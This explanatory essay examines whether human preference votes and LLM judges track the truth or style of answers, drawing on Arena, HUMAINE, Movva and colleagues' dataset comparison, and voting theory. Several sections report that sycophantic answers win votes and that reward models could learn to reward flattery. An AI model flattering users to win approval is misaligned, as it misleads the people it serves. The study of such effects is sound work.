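The direction of a bias can depend on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred longer answers that were no better, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually, and correctly, preferred the longer one. A common remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, but this doesn't help every judge on every task. On a set of deliberately tricky pairs, it lowered three judges' accuracy by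 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

People were more accurate than LLM judges in every condition Khan and colleagues tested, but those judges were models from 2023. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ordinary LLM judges ended up more accurate than people, probably because they had more prior knowledge of the claims. Such knowledge helps in checking facts, but not in deciding whether a user would prefer a rhyming poem.

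A program that checks answers directly avoids style biases, but only some tasks have answers it can check. Even then, the check may be too shallow, as the two simple tests were in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

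## Does preference data track quality, truth or style?

Frick, Li and colleagues report in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* that a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 59.8% of Chatbot Arena votes on hard prompts. They also report that on questions with known answers, the same rule picks a correct answer over an incorrect one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This gap is a problem only if votes should measure correctness, and people who work with preference data disagree about that.

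### Testing a measurement

If a driving test is a valid measure of safe driving, its results should agree with independent measures, such as an instructor's opinion after months of lessons. The results shouldn't depend on irrelevant features, such as the color of the car. They should also predict later outcomes, so people who pass should have fewer accidents than people who fail.

The same tests apply to preference data. If votes measure accuracy, they should agree with fact-checks, stay the same when an answer gets longer without getting better, and predict whether people who act on the answer do well. Votes can be valid for one purpose but not another. For example, they might predict which chatbot people will keep using but not which one is more accurate.

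Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings record no opinion at all. They list four signs of a genuine preference: it tends to stay stable over time, hold when the wording changes, predict what the person does, and fit with the person's related attitudes.

### Votes as a record of what users want

Frick and colleagues, who include Arena's founders, write that combining many people's votes gives an "unbiased estimate of real-world human preference". "Unbiased" is used here in the statistical sense, meaning that the estimate is right on average. If 60% of visitors choose longer answers just because they like length, the estimate will average 60%.

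This view is hard to fault when a request has no right answer. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use in those cases. If most readers prefer the rhyming poem about the goldfish, no further fact about which poem is better could show they are wrong. Arena's visitors also write their own prompts, so anyone who overrules them has to claim to know what they wanted better than they do.

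But the estimate describes only the people who vote. Frick and colleagues' 16,038 votes came from 6,120 visitors to one website, who may want different things from people who use a chatbot at work. People can also choose something for reasons other than preferring it, a point Lambert traces to the economist Amartya Sen. For example, Arena reveals the models' names only after a vote, so a curious visitor might pick an answer at random to find out which model wrote it.

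### Votes and correct answers

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark that tests reward models against both votes and correctness. For correctness, they used five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. Four language models each answered the questions 32 times, and a program marked every answer. A reward model then had to pick the correct answer from each pair of answers by the same language model.

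They also tested whether these results predict what happens in training. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, then entered the copies in Arena and collected 12,190 votes. The table shows five of the nine, along with the length rule.

| Judge | Agreement with votes on hard prompts | Correct answer chosen | Arena score of the trained model |
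|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| OffsetBias | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| Always the longer answer | 59.8% | 46% | – |

OffsetBias agrees with voters slightly less often than the length rule does, but it is far better at recognizing correct answers. This result and the finding by Hosking and colleagues that raters miss errors in assertive answers both support the view that votes under-measure truth. However, nobody voted on the answers in the correctness test. Frick and colleagues assumed that experts would always prefer the correct ones. The table therefore shows that the judges rank differently under the two standards, but it doesn't show how often people choose a wrong answer.

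Agreement with individual votes was the best predictor of how well the trained models did in Arena. The benchmark's best results had a correlation of 0.77 with the final scores, while overall scores on RewardBench, the older test, had a negative one. But with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.7 for agreement with votes on hard prompts and 0.6 for correctness, a difference too small to show that either predicts better.

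The outcome in this experiment was also a set of Arena votes, so the experiment shows that votes predict later votes, which is what Arena's founders need, but not that they predict whether an answer helped anyone. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for style, the correlations with votes fell slightly and those with correctness did not change, so some of what the votes predicted was probably voters' preference for certain styles.

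### Substance and flattery in HUMAINE

Prolific's HUMAINE study is a larger and more recent test of what wins votes. By June 2026 it had 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models from 23,707 people in the UK and the US. Each person talked to two anonymous models and compared them on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and ethics, then chose an overall winner. Language models scored the conversations on 14 features, including how well the chatbot achieved the user's goal, which Prolific calls substance. Prolific sells access to human raters, so it has a commercial interest in finding that ordinary people judge well.

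Prolific's main result is that substantive wins outnumber superficial ones by 2.49 to 1 (95% confidence interval 2.39 to 2.60). A win is substantive if the more effective answer wins without relying on length or flattery, and superficial if a less effective answer wins while being longer or more flattering.

As worded, these definitions can produce more substantive wins than superficial ones even when raters choose at random. Suppose that in 20% of pairs one answer is more effective and the other is more flattering, and that in another 20% the answers differ only in effectiveness. Random choices would produce substantive wins in 20% of all pairs and superficial wins in 10%, a ratio of 2 to 1. Prolific does not give the figures needed to calculate how much of its 2.49 ratio arises this way.

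Most votes are also neither substantive nor superficial wins. Prolific puts the gap between the two at about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 and 6 in 2026. At a ratio of 2.49 substantive wins to each superficial one, that implies about 4% to 7% of votes were superficial wins and 10% to 17% were substantive. Prolific thinks the gap is shrinking because the models have become more alike in substance, so surface features decide more of the contests.

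The odds ratios are easier to interpret because they use all 49,383 votes with scored features. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation advantage in each feature. The "within-model" figures adjust for how often each model wins overall.

| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio | Within-model win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
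| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Substance matters more than flattery. On the within-model figures, an answer would need an advantage of about 2.2 standard deviations in sycophancy to cancel a disadvantage of one in substance:

ln(1.28) / ln(1.12) = 0.247 / 0.113 = 2.2

Engagement (odds ratio 1.23) and responding to the user's particular situation (1.17) also helped an answer win after Prolific adjusted for substance. Sycophancy was almost unrelated to substance (correlation 0.04), so raters are unlikely to have favored sycophantic answers for their substance.

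Prolific's odds ratio for sycophancy fell from 1.33 to 1.12 after adjustment for model strength, which suggests that the models that won more often were, on average, more sycophantic. If weaker models were the more sycophantic ones, the adjustment would have raised the odds ratio. The drop is therefore hard to reconcile with Prolific's claims that weak models that happen to be sycophantic account for about 60% of the pooled effect, and that models that lean on flattery rank near the bottom.

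The adjustment may also remove some of the real reward for flattery. If a model wins votes by flattering users in every conversation, the regression counts those wins as part of the model's general strength, so the true effect could be larger than 1.12.

Prolific also produced a ranking that removes the estimated effects of sycophancy, length and unjustified confidence. Its correlation with the ordinary ranking is 0.99. If that is a rank correlation, the typical model moved about two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved more, falling from fifth to tenth. The close match between the rankings is good evidence that votes are a usable proxy with a modest bias, at least for ranking models and for the biases Prolific measured.

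A ranking shows only how models compare, so it would stay the same if every model became equally more flattering. A reward model trained on the votes could still learn to reward flattery. So far, Prolific has found no sign that newer models are more sycophantic than older ones.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, received top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but ranked in the bottom half for preference. Prolific concludes that a model can be more correct and less preferred. However, the marks appear to come from the language models that scored the conversations, not from fact-checks. LLM judges have their own biases, so the result may show only that they and people like different things. Slow replies could also make people like a model less without making its answers worse.

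### Why prediction stops at 66%

Prolific could predict the winner in only about 66% of comparisons from the conversations. Adjusting the method changed this by no more than half a percentage point. A method that represented the answers as lists of numbers did worse, at 59%. Asking a language model to read both conversations and pick the winner changed accuracy by about a point, even when it also saw the reasons the person had given in the past.

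In another attempt, a language model was given people's choices and generated explanations for them, such as that the winning answer cited named sources. Prolific turned these explanations into new features, then had the answers scored again without revealing which had won. Adding the features lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, as the explanations had sounded convincing only because the model's input included the result.

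If many votes record no settled preference, no method could predict them all, but the 66% figure isn't enough to tell how many such votes there are. Suppose raters would repeat 68% of their choices, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If every comparison were equally uncertain, someone who knew each rater's usual choice could predict 80% of the votes. If raters were instead certain about 36% of comparisons and chose at random on the rest, that person could predict only 68%, and Prolific's 66% would be close to the limit. To find out which is closer to the truth, Prolific would have to show people the same comparisons twice, which it plans to do.

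A better method might also exist. Prolific does not list training a reward model on the votes among its methods, though in some other datasets this works better than scoring features.

Prolific also supports the idea that 66% is a natural limit by comparing it with a percentage that measures something different. A single underlying factor explains 65% of the variance in people's ratings, and Prolific says the match is probably not a coincidence. But a random guess explains none of the variance and still picks the winner half the time. If preferences followed a bell curve, a predictor that explained 65% of their variance would pick the winner about 80% of the time.

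The single factor suggests that people form one overall impression and let it shape their separate ratings, like the halo effect in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues. But the impression does not determine every rating, because in about 17% of votes the person chose a model they had rated worse on at least one of the four dimensions. These votes count the same as the others, although the people who cast them were slightly less likely to say they would use the winner again, at 4.27 on a five-point scale compared with 4.52 when their ratings all agreed with their vote.

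Raters tended to repeat their way of deciding. Someone who showed a particular pattern of ratings once was 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again with different models. Age, country, education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of the differences between raters. So raters may judge consistently even when nobody can predict which answer they will choose.

### Different datasets reward different things

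If all preference data measured the same overall quality, different datasets should reward roughly the same features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, without choosing the features in advance.

They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model put the features into words, and a regression estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning at equal length. The table shows some of the results in percentage points.

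| Dataset | Rewarded | Penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing a request (−31) |
| HH-RLHF | Advice instead of a clarifying question (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
| PRISM | A neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
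| Reddit | Slang and informal language (+7) | – |

Some preferences, including those for direct answers and structured formatting, were common to most datasets, but others reversed from one dataset to another. For example, jokes helped an answer win on Reddit and in Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Many developers mix these datasets and so train their reward models on conflicting preferences.

A dataset can also mislead someone who doesn't read the examples. The answers in Community Alignment that mentioned sustainability seem to have lost because the question had nothing to do with it. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described their politics as center or left. A reward model could learn to penalize the subject even when a user asks about it.

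Votes can show a preference for a trait only if the answers being compared differ in it. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and often differed in whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's answers came from one model told to express diverse values, so they differed more in content. If both answers in every pair were equally accurate, the votes could not show whether raters cared about accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results don't show how much raters reward accuracy.

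The penalty for refusals was the largest effect Movva and colleagues found in Arena. In the pairs where it was strongest, one model had usually refused a toxic request properly and the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. A reward model trained on the original Arena votes scored 8.9% on a safety test, where guessing would give 25%. When they reversed 1,000 of these comparisons before training, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in the model's other abilities.

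Reversing such votes also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leaderboard score by 112 points and moved the scores of 16 of the 30 models by at least 50. Removing length and flattery from Prolific's ranking had a much smaller effect. The two results are not directly comparable, because reversing a vote is a stronger correction than discounting it. But they suggest that how much readers can trust a leaderboard depends on which preferences they would overrule.

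The people who voted for unsafe answers may have known what they wanted. If so, their votes are a valid measure of user preference, but a developer would still have good reason not to train on them.

### What pooling does to disagreement

Even if all votes are sincere, combining them can produce scores that most raters would reject. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others by 55 to 45. But a Bradley–Terry model trained on these choices gives Y the highest score.

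Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why. They prove that when the data contain every pair equally often, the fitted scores put answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule ranks each answer by its average share of the votes against the others:

X: (55 + 55) / 2 = 55%

Y: (45 + 100) / 2 = 72.5%

Z: (45 + 0) / 2 = 22.5%

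Everyone prefers Y to Z, and those unanimous wins raise Y's fitted score to 0.53 above X's. The model therefore predicts that Y will beat X in 63% of their comparisons, although Y actually wins 45%. Without the comparisons involving Z, X would rank first.

Y may be a sensible compromise, because 45% of raters rank X last and nobody ranks Y last. But using the formula means choosing that compromise over the majority's favorite, and a developer may not know they have made that choice. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can satisfy all of a short list of basic fairness conditions, so switching to another rule would not avoid every problem. Lambert lists this theorem among the early limits economists found in theories of preference.

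The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55% claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 45% and Z's would rise to 50%. X would then win with 55%.

Comparisons leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information costs 80% of users one point of benefit each, because it wastes their time, and gives the other 20% a benefit of 20 points. The average effect is

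0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

but the information loses the vote 80 to 20, and training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, however many it has. Ignoring intensity has an advantage too, since it stops a small group with extreme views from deciding everything.

The pooled judgments can also rest on different criteria. In one part of HH-RLHF, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in another they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

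Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, then judge the answer by the bottom of its range. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it scores low. In one version, this cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences, even when developers can measure them accurately.

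A preference vote records which reply a person chose, but not the reasons or values behind the choice. One person may choose a reply because it is kind and another because it is accurate, but their votes look the same in the data. Those votes therefore don't determine how a reward model trained on them should score replies when kindness and accuracy conflict.

Using a single score also means assuming that people can weigh all their values against each other. Suppose a rater can't decide between a frank reply and a comforting one. If the two were equal, fixing a typo in the comforting reply should make the rater prefer it. If the rater is still undecided, the replies were not equal. No pair of numbers describes the rater's view, but a forced choice still produces a number.

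Inferring values from choices requires an assumption about how people make mistakes. A common one is that the probability of choosing an option, c, is proportional to

exp(β × expected value of c)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. It treats mistakes as random, while real people make systematic ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that choices alone, even with a preference for simpler explanations, can't distinguish someone who pursues their goals from someone who consistently acts against them. The proof describes an extreme case of a familiar problem, which is that votes can't separate a taste for length from a bias toward it.

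A preference can be consistent and still be unacceptable, as when someone steadily wants help to hurt another person. Preferences also change over time and from one setting to another, so "do what the user prefers" may not specify a single course of action. People can also have preferences about their preferences, as the economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1984. A user may enjoy reassurance about a quarrel and still wish they were better at hearing criticism. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to repair a conflict.

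Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its role, and that everyone it affects should have a say in those standards. For example, students might prefer a tutor who gives them the answers, but a good tutor makes them do some of the work. Different systems would follow different standards, so nobody would have to combine all human preferences into one score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a score from people's choices can work for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade one value off against another.

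Agreeing on the standards is difficult. People who disagree about which answer is better may also disagree about what a good assistant would do, and a developer could present its own preferences as the standard for a good assistant. Votes at least give users a way to object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad review and a research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one claim.

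Someone also has to judge whether each answer meets the standard. Asking raters "Which reply would a good tutor give?" lets them mark down a reply they personally enjoyed, which a simple vote doesn't encourage. But they may still miss an error stated confidently or let a first impression affect their other judgments, as the raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiments seem to have done.
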